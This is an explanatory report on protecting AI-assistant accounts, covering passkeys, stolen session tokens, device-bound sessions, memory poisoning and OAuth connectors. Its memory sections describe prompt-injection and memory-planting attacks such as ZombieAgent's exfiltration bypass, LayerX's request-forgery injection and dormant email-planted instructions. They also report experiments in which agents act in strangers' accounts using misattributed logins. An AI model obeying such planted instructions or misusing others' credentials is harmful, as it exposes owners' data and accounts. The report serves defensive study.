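The newest field data concern what criminals steal after sign-in. In the free batch of stolen files from August 2026 in which Okta counted Anthropic session tokens, its researchers also found 2,937 encrypted sign-in tokens, most of them set by OpenAI. A thief can use these tokens without decrypting them, by sending them back to the site. Including tokens in a related, unencrypted format, 1,843 had not expired when the batch came out. Okta concludes that passkeys have made takeover by password harder but do not stop a thief from using a stolen session token.

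Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often intruders get into accounts with passkeys compared with accounts that use codes. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, reports that more than 500 million Amazon customers use passkeys, but that figure measures adoption, not takeovers prevented. The case for passkeys on assistant accounts therefore rests on how passkeys work, plus older data from email and work accounts. It is still a strong case, because passkeys work the same way whatever kind of account they protect.

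NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) reach much the same view of codes by looking at how they work. The guidelines set the current rules for sign-in to American government services and do not bind AI companies. No code that a person types counts as phishing-resistant. Services may not use email as a second channel for sign-in, and they may use text messages only with extra conditions. They also may not rely on a prompt that only asks the owner to compare two numbers and approve, because attackers send so many requests that some people approve one to make them stop. A similar prompt came second only to security keys in Google's 2018 data. Services must offer a phishing-resistant option at the middle of three security levels and require one at the highest.

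The guideline also distinguishes passkeys that can be copied from those that can't. Many passkeys sync through a cloud account, such as Apple's iCloud Keychain, so that they work on all of the owner's devices. A criminal who takes over that account could also get the private key. A hardware security key never releases its private key, which is why NIST accepts only keys of that kind at its highest level. Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, reports in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI has also required hardware-backed passkeys from individual members of its cybersecurity programme since 1 September 2026. For most people a synced passkey is the better choice, because losing a phone is much more common than losing control of a well-protected cloud account.

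### When the password still works

An ordinary ChatGPT account with a passkey can still be opened without it. OpenAI explains in its help pages that the passkey becomes the default sign-in method and that a "Try another method" button leads back to the password. Someone with a leaked password can press that button on the real site and avoid the passkey, so the account is only as safe as its password and any second factor the owner has set up. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* points out that many services make the same compromise, which severely limits what the passkey adds.

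In 2018, if an account had a registered phone, Google offered only sign-in checks that used a device, and an attacker who failed one could not switch to an easier kind. Owners who had left their phones at home were also locked out until they got back to a familiar device or network.

Claude accounts have no passwords. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* lists two ways to sign in, a Google account or a link sent by email, and does not list passkeys. This removes the risk of password reuse, but the emailed link lets anyone with access to the owner's mailbox sign in. The link also appears open to a relay attack. If someone opens it on a different device from the one that requested it, Anthropic shows a code to type into the first device. A criminal could request the link, wait for the owner to open it, and use a fake page to ask for the code.

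Claude users can better protect their accounts by signing up with a Gmail address and allowing only passkeys or security keys on that Google account. Both ways of signing in to Claude then depend on the same phishing-resistant sign-in. If the Google account still allows weaker methods, the Claude account shares their weaknesses. Paubox reported that after the August thefts, Anthropic told affected users to secure the mailbox they use for Claude with a new password and two-factor authentication. This is good advice because anyone who controls the mailbox can get back into the Claude account even after Anthropic has ended every session.

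### What Advanced Account Security changes

On 30 April 2026, OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security, an option that removes the fallbacks. It protects ChatGPT, as well as OpenAI's coding agent Codex if the owner uses the same login for both. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the owner needs two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which must work across devices. Two hardware keys qualify, as does a synced passkey plus a hardware key. The owner also saves a set of single-use recovery keys. OpenAI then signs the account out everywhere.

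From then on the password doesn't work, and neither do sign-in codes or account recovery by email or text message. Sessions expire sooner, although OpenAI didn't say by how much, and the owner gets an email whenever someone logs in. OpenAI also stops using the account's conversations for training, which helps privacy but has nothing to do with takeover.

OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password, add or remove sign-in methods, or switch the protection off for an owner who is locked out. This blocks a common form of account takeover, in which a criminal phones support and pretends to be a customer who has lost access. Staff who can restore access because of a convincing story can also be tricked into giving it to an impostor, so removing that power is safer than training them to be suspicious.

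The ban on email and text-message recovery also stops criminals from getting in through a hijacked phone number or mailbox. A criminal can persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receive the victim's codes. In Google's study, phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, twice their success rate with text messages. The researchers suspected that some phishers had access to the backup mailbox.

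Not everyone can use the setting. OpenAI does not offer it for company-managed accounts, where the company's own sign-in system sets the rules. People who signed up with only a phone number can't add a passkey.

### The risk of lockout

An owner who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account for good, with its chats and memories.

People often don't have their backup sign-in methods at hand. Thomas and Moscicki reported that when Google challenged a random sample of ordinary users, 38% did not have their phone with them and 34% could not recall their secondary email address. Doerfler and colleagues found that printed backup codes succeeded in only 7% of recovery attempts, plus or minus 6 points. Many of those people gave up or chose another method, so the figure doesn't mean that 93% had lost the codes. But with OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, there may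 be no other method to choose. More than 97% of Google's users got into their accounts within a short time, and some of them will have used the kinds of fallback that OpenAI's setting removes.

The invented figures from the first section allow a rough comparison. Halving the chance of takeover from 2% to 1% a year saved $93 a year for an account with memory, connectors and a dot, and $10 for an account with only chats. If losing the account for good would cost its owner $2,000, the setting is worthwhile for the first account if it adds less than 93 / 2,000, or about 4.7 percentage points, to the yearly chance of permanent lockout. For the chat-only account, the limit is 0.5 points. An owner with little connected to the assistant could reasonably decide against the setting, while someone whose dot reads their mail should probably enrol.

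A careful owner can keep the added chance well below 4.7%, provided the backups can't all be lost at once. If one passkey is on a phone and another is on a laptop, a thief who takes the bag holding both devices takes both passkeys. Two passkeys in one cloud account can both be lost with that account, and recovery keys saved on the laptop are lost with the laptop. If the owner keeps a security key in a drawer at home and recovery keys on paper somewhere else, at least one of those backups would survive nearly any single accident.

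OpenAI also waits 48 hours after someone enters a valid recovery key before unlocking the account. If the recovery keys were stolen, the delay gives the owner a chance to notice and replace them, which makes the old ones useless. But if the owner is locked out while an intruder uses the account through a stolen session, the delay gives the intruder more time. At the first section's invented rate of $200 of harm an hour, the wait would cost $9,600, so locked-out owners need a faster way to freeze the account.

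### What stays open after sign-in

A passkey protects only the sign-in, so the malware behind the August thefts from Claude users would have worked equally well if every victim had signed in with a hardware key. Of the protections in Advanced Account Security, only the shorter sessions clearly help against this kind of theft. Login alerts may not help, because someone who replays a stolen token doesn't log in. The list of active sessions may show nothing new either, because the copied token belongs to a session the owner opened.

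Passkeys also can't protect against hostile code inside the genuine site, as in the Parameter Labs attack on ChatGPT. The browser was connected to the real chatgpt.com, so checking the web address would not have detected the attack.

An intruder with a stolen session might use the security settings to keep access to the account. OpenAI's published steps for adding a passkey to an ordinary ChatGPT account start from being signed in and mention no further proof of identity. If OpenAI asks for none, an intruder could register a passkey on their own device and return after the owner had changed the password and ended every session. The steps for replacing recovery keys under Advanced Account Security don't mention a further check either, and replacing the keys would cancel the owner's copies. OpenAI says only that a user turning off Advanced Account Security "may be asked" for a secure sign-in.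 OpenAI may well be stricter in practice than its help pages suggest. Requiring a fresh passkey signature for all three changes would cause owners very little inconvenience, since they rarely make them.

### Binding a session to one device

Google's engineers have tried to make copied tokens useless on any other computer. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from reading a browser's cookies on any operating system, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. Their method accepts that the theft will happen and makes the stolen cookie expire within minutes. It works much like a passkey that the browser uses by itself:

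1. After an ordinary sign-in, the site tells the browser that it supports bound sessions.
2. The browser creates a new key pair in the computer's security chip and sends the site the public key. The chip never releases the private key.
3. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
4. When the cookie expires, the site sends a challenge. The browser has the chip sign it, and the site issues a fresh cookie. The owner notices nothing.

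A thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires, perhaps for five minutes. The site then requires a signature that only the owner's computer can make. Each site gets its own key, so companies can't use the keys to track people from one site to another.

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google tried an early version, but give no number. The claim is plausible, since the criminal market depends on selling sessions for use on other machines. It is harder to know how much criminals have lost overall and how many have switched to other methods.

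Malware that stays on the owner's computer can get around device-bound sessions by acting through the owner's browser, or by sending the criminal each new cookie as the browser receives it. This is slower and riskier for the criminal than copying a file once and selling it. Binding also does not stop phishing. If an owner signs in through a phishing relay, the session begins on the criminal's machine, and the site would bind it to the criminal's chip. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025) therefore treats passkeys and bound sessions as a pair, with passkeys protecting the sign-in and bound sessions protecting what follows. Delitz's employer, Corbado, sells passkey software, but this division is correct.

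Browser support was partial when Delitz checked it on 3 October 2026. Chrome supported bound sessions on Windows and was extending them to Macs, and Microsoft listed the feature in version 147 of its Edge browser. Apple had announced no plans for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the design. None of these browsers supported it on phones. The security researcher Helme found that a Mac with a suitable version of Chrome still couldn't create the key, because Google had placed it in a comparison group with the feature turned off. Sites can offer the protection without shutting out browsers that lack it, because those browsers use an ordinary cookie instead. However, the account owner may not know whether a session is protected.

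Each site also has to add support for binding. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that binding was on by default in Chrome on Windows for business customers and available to personal accounts too. This should cover Google's assistant, Gemini, because Google uses one sign-in for all its services. In Okta's batch from two months later, 94% of the Google tokens had not reached their expiry date. That doesn't show that binding failed, because the infected machines may have used other browsers and Google may reject a token before its expiry date.

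OpenAI doesn't mention device binding among the protections in Advanced Account Security, and Anthropic doesn't mention it on its sign-in page. The August intruder could use copied Claude sessions, so those sessions can't have been effectively bound to a device. Signing in to Claude through Google doesn't fix this, because Google's session may be tied to the computer but Claude then issues its own. Google's engineers are working on extending the binding from the company that checks the sign-in to the site that relies on it.

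Bound sessions would be the most useful next step for both companies. Owners would have nothing to set up and no keys to lose, and the method targets the kind of theft that criminals have used against assistant accounts. Sessions in Safari, in Firefox and on phones would still lack this protection, as would the tokens that desktop and command-line programs store outside the browser. For those programs, Okta recommends proof of possession, a similar technique that lets only the program that received a token use it.

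The table shows how each of four controls, used alone, affects each route into an account. "Fallbacks on" means an ordinary account where the password still works, and "passkeys only" means an account under the rules of Advanced Account Security.

| Attack route | Password and code | Passkey, fallbacks on | Passkeys only | Device-bound session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password leaked from another site | Stops nearly all | Depends on the second factor | Stops | No effect |
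| Fake site that relays the sign-in | Fails | Stops it unless the owner uses a fallback | Stops | No effect |
| Hijacked mailbox or phone number | Fails if recovery or codes go there | Same weakness | Stops | No effect |
| Impostor persuades support staff | Depends on the staff | Depends on the staff | Stops | No effect |
| Takeover of the cloud account that syncs the passkeys | Not applicable | Fails | Fails, unless the owner uses only hardware keys | No effect |
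| Copied session token, used on another computer | Fails | Fails | Shortens the access | Cuts it to minutes |
| Malware acting on the owner's own computer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hostile code inside the genuine site | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

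## What an intruder gains from persistent memory

An intruder who gets past the sign-in can read and change what the assistant has stored about its owner. The harm from reading is immediate, but an altered memory may cause harm weeks after the intruder has gone.

### How memory works

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next by itself. The service around it saves text and gives some of it back to the model later. For example, if an owner asks ChatGPT in March for help with a letter to a divorce lawyer, the service may give the model text saved from that conversation when the owner asks for advice about savings in June.

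1. **Writing.** During the March chat the model may call a tool named "bio" to save a note such as "User is getting divorced and has a hearing in July". It does this if the owner says "remember this", but it can also save a detail without any request if the detail looks useful for later.
2. **Storage.** The service keeps the note under the owner's account, not on the owner's phone or laptop, so the note is available wherever the owner signs in.
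3. **Retrieval.** When the owner writes in June, the service picks out the stored text that seems relevant, or simply takes all of it.
4. **Insertion.** The service adds that text to the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The text often goes into the system prompt, the part that normally holds the provider's own instructions.
5. **Use.** The model's advice about savings takes the divorce into account.

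*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studies ChatGPT histories that people obtained under European data-protection law and donated to researchers, which contained 2,050 memory entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which looks at health information in ChatGPT accounts, also takes its memory entries from users' data files. Anyone who obtained such a file would therefore have the user's memory entries as well as the chats.

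Since April 2025, OpenAI has supplemented saved notes with a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through many past chats and writes a synthesis of them. A remark in an old chat can therefore get into memory even if nobody asked ChatGPT to remember it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a much more capable version in June 2026 that also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore" after the trip.

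Storage and retrieval differ a good deal between assistants. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, tested four common designs:

- A saved list holds short notes, and the whole list goes into the system prompt every time. ChatGPT's saved memories work roughly like this.
- In a fact store, another model extracts facts from each exchange and reconciles them with the old ones. The ten facts closest in meaning to the owner's new message go into the prompt.
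- A searchable archive cuts past conversations into pieces of about 512 characters and brings back the eight closest pieces.
- A running transcript keeps recent conversations whole and drops the oldest text when space runs out.

ChatGPT probably combines several methods of remembering. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on Embrace The Red, that saved memories sat in the system prompt. Willison had guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats, but concluded from Rehberger's work that it instead kept a detailed summary of them in the system prompt. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer.

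Piet and colleagues point out that developers train models to trust the system prompt more than an incoming email. If an assistant loads its memory into the system prompt, an instruction saved in memory gets that extra trust even if it originally came from an email.

### A ready-made profile of the owner

Memory saves an intruder much of the work of reading through a stranger's chats. Anyone signed in to the account can read the highlights in the memory summary, and OpenAI advises people who want more detail on a topic to "just chat with the model". An intruder can do the same. Asking the model may be the only way to see what a dot remembers, since even the owner can't open a list of its memories.

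The test messages that Piet and colleagues wrote for their experiments resemble what people tell an assistant. One invented user names a lawyer and law firm, the county where the case is pending, and the opposing party, an ex-spouse. A fraudster with these details could phone just before the hearing, pose as the firm's billing office and ask for an urgent payment. Another invented user gives the name of a bank, the savings balance and the lender on a $45,000 loan, which is most of what a caller needs to pose convincingly as the bank.

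The same profile would help an intruder impersonate the owner, because it can show whom the owner works with, on what, and how the owner likes to write. An intruder could also use details of health problems, affairs or legal trouble for extortion. Security questions are already weak protection, and memory may contain the answers, such as a pet's name or the town where the owner grew up.

There is very little evidence that criminals have used an assistant's memory in these ways. The best-documented theft involved OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and that stores its memory there in ordinary files. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that analyses infostealer data, reported a real infection that had copied these files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* lists the stolen data as the owner's email address, a token for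 connecting to the agent, the private key of the owner's device, and the memory files, which Hudson Rock thought probably held daily logs of the owner's activities.

The thief probably took the assistant's memory files by accident. Hudson Rock told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware may have been searching for ordinary secrets and "inadvertently struck gold". It expects malware developers to release modules designed for assistants' files. Hudson Rock also ran the stolen files through its own AI system, which worked out how an attacker could combine the tokens, keys and personal details. An attacker could therefore do this analysis with little effort, but nobody has reported that the thief did.

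eSentire likewise lists targeted phishing, extortion and theft of trade secrets as things a criminal could do with a heavy user's ChatGPT history, and presents them as possibilities. Some cases may have gone unrecognised, because the victim of a well-informed phone call has no way of knowing where the caller learned the details. Still, the profile is a plausible danger rather than a documented crime wave, and owners should weigh it accordingly.

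### Planting memories from outside the account

There is much better evidence on writing to memory, though it comes from researchers, who have changed what an assistant remembers without signing in to the account.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT that the security company reported to OpenAI in September 2025. The attack started with a file containing hidden instructions. If the owner shared the file with ChatGPT, the instructions added two rules to memory. One rule was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the owner sent a message, and to do what the email said. The other was to save any sensitive information the owner mentioned.

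To prevent attacks like this, OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector, and from opening web addresses that an attacker had put into memory. Radware got around these limits by having ChatGPT read memory before it used the mail connector, and by keeping the web addresses in the email. ChatGPT also would not add data to a web address, since that would send the data to the site's owner. Radware therefore supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses one at a time.

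The planted rules kept working in new chats. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Radware reported a 100% success rate for an improved version, without saying how many attempts that covered. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how the fix works, so it's hard to tell whether OpenAI blocked the whole approach or only this version.

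In October 2025, just after OpenAI released its Atlas browser, LayerX, which sells browser security, announced another way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. An owner who is signed in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page. The page makes the browser send ChatGPT a request, and the browser automatically attaches the owner's session, so ChatGPT treats the request as the owner's. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. The request writes hidden instructions into memory that take effect the next time the owner asks for something. In LayerX's demonstration, the owner asked for a script, and ChatGPT added code that would fetch and run a program from the attacker's server.

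The flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because they are signed in by default and because Atlas stopped only 6 of the 103 malicious pages in LayerX's test (about 6%), while Chrome stopped 47%. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't judge how reliably the memory request worked. The planted memory is stored with the account, so if the owner clicks the link at home, the instructions are also there when they use the account at work.

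Piet and colleagues measured how long a planted instruction can stay dormant. They built an email assistant with invented users and sent it one malicious email. If the email worked, the assistant saved a hidden instruction to wait until the owner discussed money, health, law, tax or identity documents, and then email the owner's message to the attacker. The assistant then went through 100 harmless sessions before the owner raised one of these topics.

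An automated search wrote the emails by generating variants, testing each against the assistant, and improving the ones that came closest to working. The researchers then tried the best email on invented users the search had never seen, with 20 test cases for each design. The percentages measure how often the owner's message reached the attacker after the 100 harmless sessions.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with the email written for GPT-5-mini |
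|---|---|---|---|
| Saved list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Fact store | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable archive | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Running transcript | 100% | 60% | 35% |

With Gemini, waiting through more sessions made no consistent difference, though individual results were noisy. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times for the running transcript, the attack succeeded completely in 14 runs and much less often in the other six. The GPT-5 figures are probably too low, since nobody optimised the email against that model. The saved list results are somewhat reassuring for ChatGPT users, because an OpenAI model with this design, which is like ChatGPT's saved memories, resisted most attacks. However, Dreaming draws on whole conversations, and the designs that did so were easier to attack.

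### What a signed-in intruder could add

None of these attackers had taken over the account. Radware's attack needed the owner to share a file, LayerX's needed the owner to click, and the one by Piet and colleagues needed the assistant to read an email and follow its instructions. LayerX's attack comes closest to a takeover because it uses the owner's session, but only to send a request.

An intruder with the account can plant a memory by typing "remember that" followed by the text to be saved. This avoids the hardest part of the attacks above, which is getting a model to treat a stranger's text as worth saving. The intruder can also open a new chat, raise the topic, and reword the memory if it doesn't have the intended effect. Piet and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an attacker who learns nothing unless the stolen data arrives.

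A false fact might also do more for an intruder than a hidden instruction. A memory entry that gives the intruder's email address as the new address of the owner's accountant contains no command, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions would not flag it. An intruder who has read the rest of the memory can use the accountant's real name and match the style of the other entries. If the owner asks the assistant months later to send the accountant this year's papers, the assistant could send them to the intruder.

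A signed-in intruder can also write to memory indirectly, because ChatGPT's memory draws on chat history as well as saved notes. The intruder could hold an ordinary-looking conversation about the new accountant, which the dreaming process could then add to memory. If the owner once told ChatGPT to be suspicious of a certain caller, the intruder could also delete that memory or select "Don't mention this again".

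The closest experimental evidence comes from a Princeton study of agents that handle cryptocurrency. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes how someone could use a chat message to put a false rule into such an agent's long-term memory, which the agent later followed for a different user. The researchers ran four models through more than 500 attack cases, and even the strongest models followed false memories more than half the time. Those models are now old. But marking outside text with special tags, which worked well against ordinary prompt injection, did nothing against false memories. That result depends less on the age of the model, because a false memory no longer looks like outside text.

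There appears to be no public case of a criminal planting memories after taking over an account. People who steal accounts to resell computing power have little reason to plant them. The tactic would suit a patient attacker with a particular victim in mind, and the account's owner would find it hard to notice.

### An experiment with other people's logins

Memory can also contain passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how assistants that serve many people from one shared memory handle a password belonging to somebody else. If the assistant saves Alice's airline login while helping Alice, it may retrieve the login while helping Bob and change Alice's flight. This is a confused deputy, a program that uses one person's authority to serve another. The experiment did not include an attacker.

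The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated world in which 99 invented people have accounts on copies of services such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. They separated three events that earlier work had often run together. Exposure means that another person's login reaches the prompt. Misuse means that the agent acts in that person's account. Harm means that something in the account changes. The chance of harm is the product of three factors:

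Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse, given exposure) × Pr(harm, given misuse)

The shared memory held all 763 logins the invented people had used. For each of 414 tasks, the researchers checked the five notes the memory system retrieved. These notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. Across 54 ways of setting up the memory, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only giving each user a separate memory brought it to zero.

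But the agents rarely acted on these logins. A DeepSeek model did so in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30 runs with the second kind of note.

So and colleagues then built a stress test to find out when agents do misuse a login. They replaced the user's login for one app with another person's working login, under a heading that called the entries credentials from "my previous sessions". Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent acted in the other person's account, for each of four ways of writing down the same login.

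| Model | Plain record, no owner | Record with the owner's name at the end | Note about an earlier session, no owner | The same note, naming the owner | Plain record: runs that changed the other account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
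| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 | 14 |

With the plain record, the models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 changed a stranger's account in 15 of 35 runs (43%). This figure understates the damage because it excludes runs that only read the stranger's data, which was the usual result with Gmail.

The agents seldom noticed that they had entered the wrong account. In an earlier round of tests, DeepSeek looked up whose account it had entered in 12 of 98 runs, and Sonnet in 5 of 116. The standard test of whether a task succeeded often missed the mistake too. In one run, DeepSeek bought earbuds with another person's saved card, even though that person's name appeared next to the login, and the run still passed all nine checks.

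Naming the owner in the note itself ("Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail...") cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305 on the same tasks, over both rounds. The improvement came from four of the seven models, since the other three hardly ever misused the note even without a name. It persisted when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't merely matching names to email addresses. Instructing the agent to use only the requester's logins helped much less, cutting Sonnet's misuse from 31 runs to 25. However, when memory held only the user's own logins, each model tested completed three to five fewer tasks with named notes than with no memory at all.

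These results come from one simulated world, and mostly from notes that the researchers wrote to a template. In a simulated shop whose agent must verify a customer before acting, the memory system retrieved another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but this caused no extra misuse. According to So and colleagues, the stress test is deliberately risky and does not estimate how often such mistakes happen.

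An intruder could create that arrangement on purpose. The danger arose when the user's own login was missing and there was a single login that belonged to someone else but looked like the user's. When the user's real login was also present, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet. Someone who can edit the owner's memory can delete the real login and save one for an account that the intruder controls. If the owner then asks the assistant to upload tax documents to cloud storage, the documents could go to the intruder's account. This is an inference, since the experiment used other users' accounts and not an attacker's, but the agent's error would be the same. The risk applies only to assistants that sign in with stored passwords. Connectors avoid it by using a permission instead.

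The 84.7% figure overstates the danger from accidents, because agents usually ignored the logins they retrieved. But an intruder who signs in as one member of a team with a shared memory can ask for those logins. Even if a model refuses to print a colleague's password, the intruder could still ask it to carry out a task in the colleague's account. If an intruder gets into any one account, the company should therefore treat every login in the shared memory as exposed.

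### Recording where a memory came from

So et al. recommend that an assistant record the owner of a login when saving it, because the owner is hard to identify later. A language model given a list of all the users could identify the owner of only 69% of notes that didn't name one, and of none when the username was a phone number.

The record is useful only if it is accurate. When the researchers wrote the requester's name beside another person's login, misuse rose again, to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek and 19 for Sonnet. When the false name came at the start of the line, misuse occurred in 32 and 30 runs. For this reason, So and colleagues want the name to come from an authenticated session, in which the service has checked who signed in. This works against an honest mix-up. After a takeover, however, the intruder has the authenticated session, so the service would record everything the intruder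 saves as the owner's own words.

Recording the device a memory came from would work better. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes labelling each piece of stored text with the channel it came through, the person it came from and the device they used. Anything the agent derives from that text inherits the labels, so a summary of a stranger's email still counts as coming from the stranger. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust. If an intruder used a copied session to type a memory on an unknown computer, the memory would be labelled with the owner's name but with a device the owner had not trusted.

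The label is reliable only for device-bound sessions, because the service has to be able to recognise the device. An intruder could still defeat it by running malware on the owner's computer or by registering a new device. Maloyan and Namiot assume the attacker has done neither.

ChatGPT already shows owners some of this information. Under an answer that used personal context, it may display Sources, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email, though OpenAI says the list may not include every factor that shaped the response. Some plans also keep a version history of saved memories. Sources might expose a crude false memory, but OpenAI's description does not suggest that they show which device was used to create it. A saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted, so an intruder could perhaps plant a memory and then delete the conversation, leaving the owner little evidence of where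 the memory came from.

### Checking a memory before it triggers an action

Piet and colleagues tested four memory defences. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable archive. Usefulness is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task when there is no attack. The last column shows how each defence would treat a memory that an intruder types into the account, which their study did not cover.

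| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness | Memory typed by a signed-in intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Gets in |
| Save only what the user writes | 5% | 89% | Gets in, because the intruder is writing as the user |
| Save nothing from a session that has read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Gets in, if the intruder doesn't open the inbox first |
| Cut memories into pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Gets in, since a false fact can be short |
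| Block sending after the session has touched suspect content or memories | 0% | 71% | Gets in with a clean label, but the block on sending still applies after the assistant reads the inbox |

The first three rules control what gets into memory and assume that the user is honest. The last controls what the assistant can do afterwards. Piet and colleagues proved that it stops their attack whatever the model does, but their proof also assumes an honest user. An intruder's memory would be labelled clean. If the owner later asked the assistant to read the inbox, the assistant couldn't send email in that session, whoever had written the memory. But if the owner only typed a question about tax, a planted instruction to forward the question could still work.

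This defence also stops an email assistant from reading a message and replying to it, which many people want it to do. A provider could ask the owner to approve the reply instead of blocking it, but that works only if the owner can see what is wrong. In the Princeton study, asking for confirmation helped little, because the agent's polite request had the attacker's address filled in as the default.

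In an example from Maloyan and Namiot, an email recommends a "daily health-check" and includes a web address, and the agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address every day. The owner asked for the job and would approve it, not knowing that a stranger had supplied the address.

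Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate outside the model that checks every stored item that could have influenced an action with lasting or outside effects. If any item has an untrusted source, the owner must approve the action. The approval covers only that exact action and destination, can be used once, and expires. It travels over a separate channel that is tied to the owner's hardware and that the model can't write to. Maloyan and Namiot have published the specification, a proof that depends on several conditions, and code for five of the ten points where the system has to intervene. They have not yet measured how many attacks the gate stops.

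During a takeover, the gate would stop an intruder who has only a copied session, because the request for approval would go to the owner's device. Afterwards, it would help only if the planted memory has an untrusted label. A simpler measure that would also help then is for the request to state where each important detail came from, for example "this address comes from a memory saved on 14 August from a new computer", because an owner who sees only the name "Accountant" will approve the payment.

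### Keeping secrets out of memory

Keeping passwords, recovery keys and card numbers out of an assistant's memory protects them from an intruder who reads it, even if the assistant can't tell the intruder from the owner. These secrets belong in a password manager or a payment service. Owners should also avoid pasting them into chats, because ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats and an intruder can read the chats directly.

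The defence is weaker for personal facts. A model can't help much with the owner's health or finances without information about them, and fraudsters want the same information. ChatGPT also saves details that the owner never asked it to keep. Owners can discuss sensitive subjects in a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories. A rule planted in memory could still affect the answers there, but the owner can prevent this by selecting "Unpersonalized" before starting, which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. The owner can't change this setting once the conversation has begun.

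Even if an owner avoids saving sensitive information, an intruder can make the assistant save it. Radware's second rule made ChatGPT do this whenever the user shared any, and an intruder could add a similar rule by hand. An intruder who kept a working session or came back later could then read what the owner had shared since. Providers could prevent much of this by refusing to store passwords and identity numbers, even when the signed-in user asks. This would annoy a few owners, but they can store passwords more safely elsewhere.

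## What an intruder gains from delegated permissions

An intruder can also use the account's connectors. Someone who takes over a ChatGPT account connected to the owner's email can read that email without the email password, and may be able to send messages from the owner's address.

### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is a standard way to let one service act in another without sharing a password. The recorded permission is called an OAuth grant. Suppose an owner wants ChatGPT to search a Gmail mailbox:

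1. The owner chooses Gmail in ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT sends the browser to Google's own site with a list of the things it wants to do.
2. The owner signs in to Google, which shows the list. Its entries are called scopes. One scope might allow reading mail and another sending it. The owner agrees or backs out.
3. Google sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a single-use code, and OpenAI's servers exchange the code for two tokens.
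4. The access token opens the mailbox but expires soon, often within an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and OpenAI's servers use it to get new access tokens, so the owner doesn't have to sign in again.
5. When the owner asks about an invoice, OpenAI's servers attach an access token to a request for matching mail. Google checks the token and its scopes, then returns the messages.

According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) for business customers, ChatGPT never receives the password for the connected service. OpenAI encrypts the tokens it stores and keeps them out of the text given to the model, which makes them harder to extract through hidden instructions in an email.

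An intruder in the ChatGPT account doesn't need to sign in to Google, because the owner did so months ago. Google now checks only that the token is valid and covers the request. It can't check who is typing into ChatGPT. OpenAI sends all connector traffic through its own network addresses, so a request from a thief in another country looks much the same to Google as one from the owner. Google's warnings about sign-ins from unfamiliar places probably won't help.

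The tokens stay on OpenAI's servers, so the intruder can normally use them only through ChatGPT and loses access to them when they lose the account. A flaw can weaken that protection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes one in Codex that could have exposed the tokens it uses on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Those tokens were short-lived, so a thief would have had to use them quickly.

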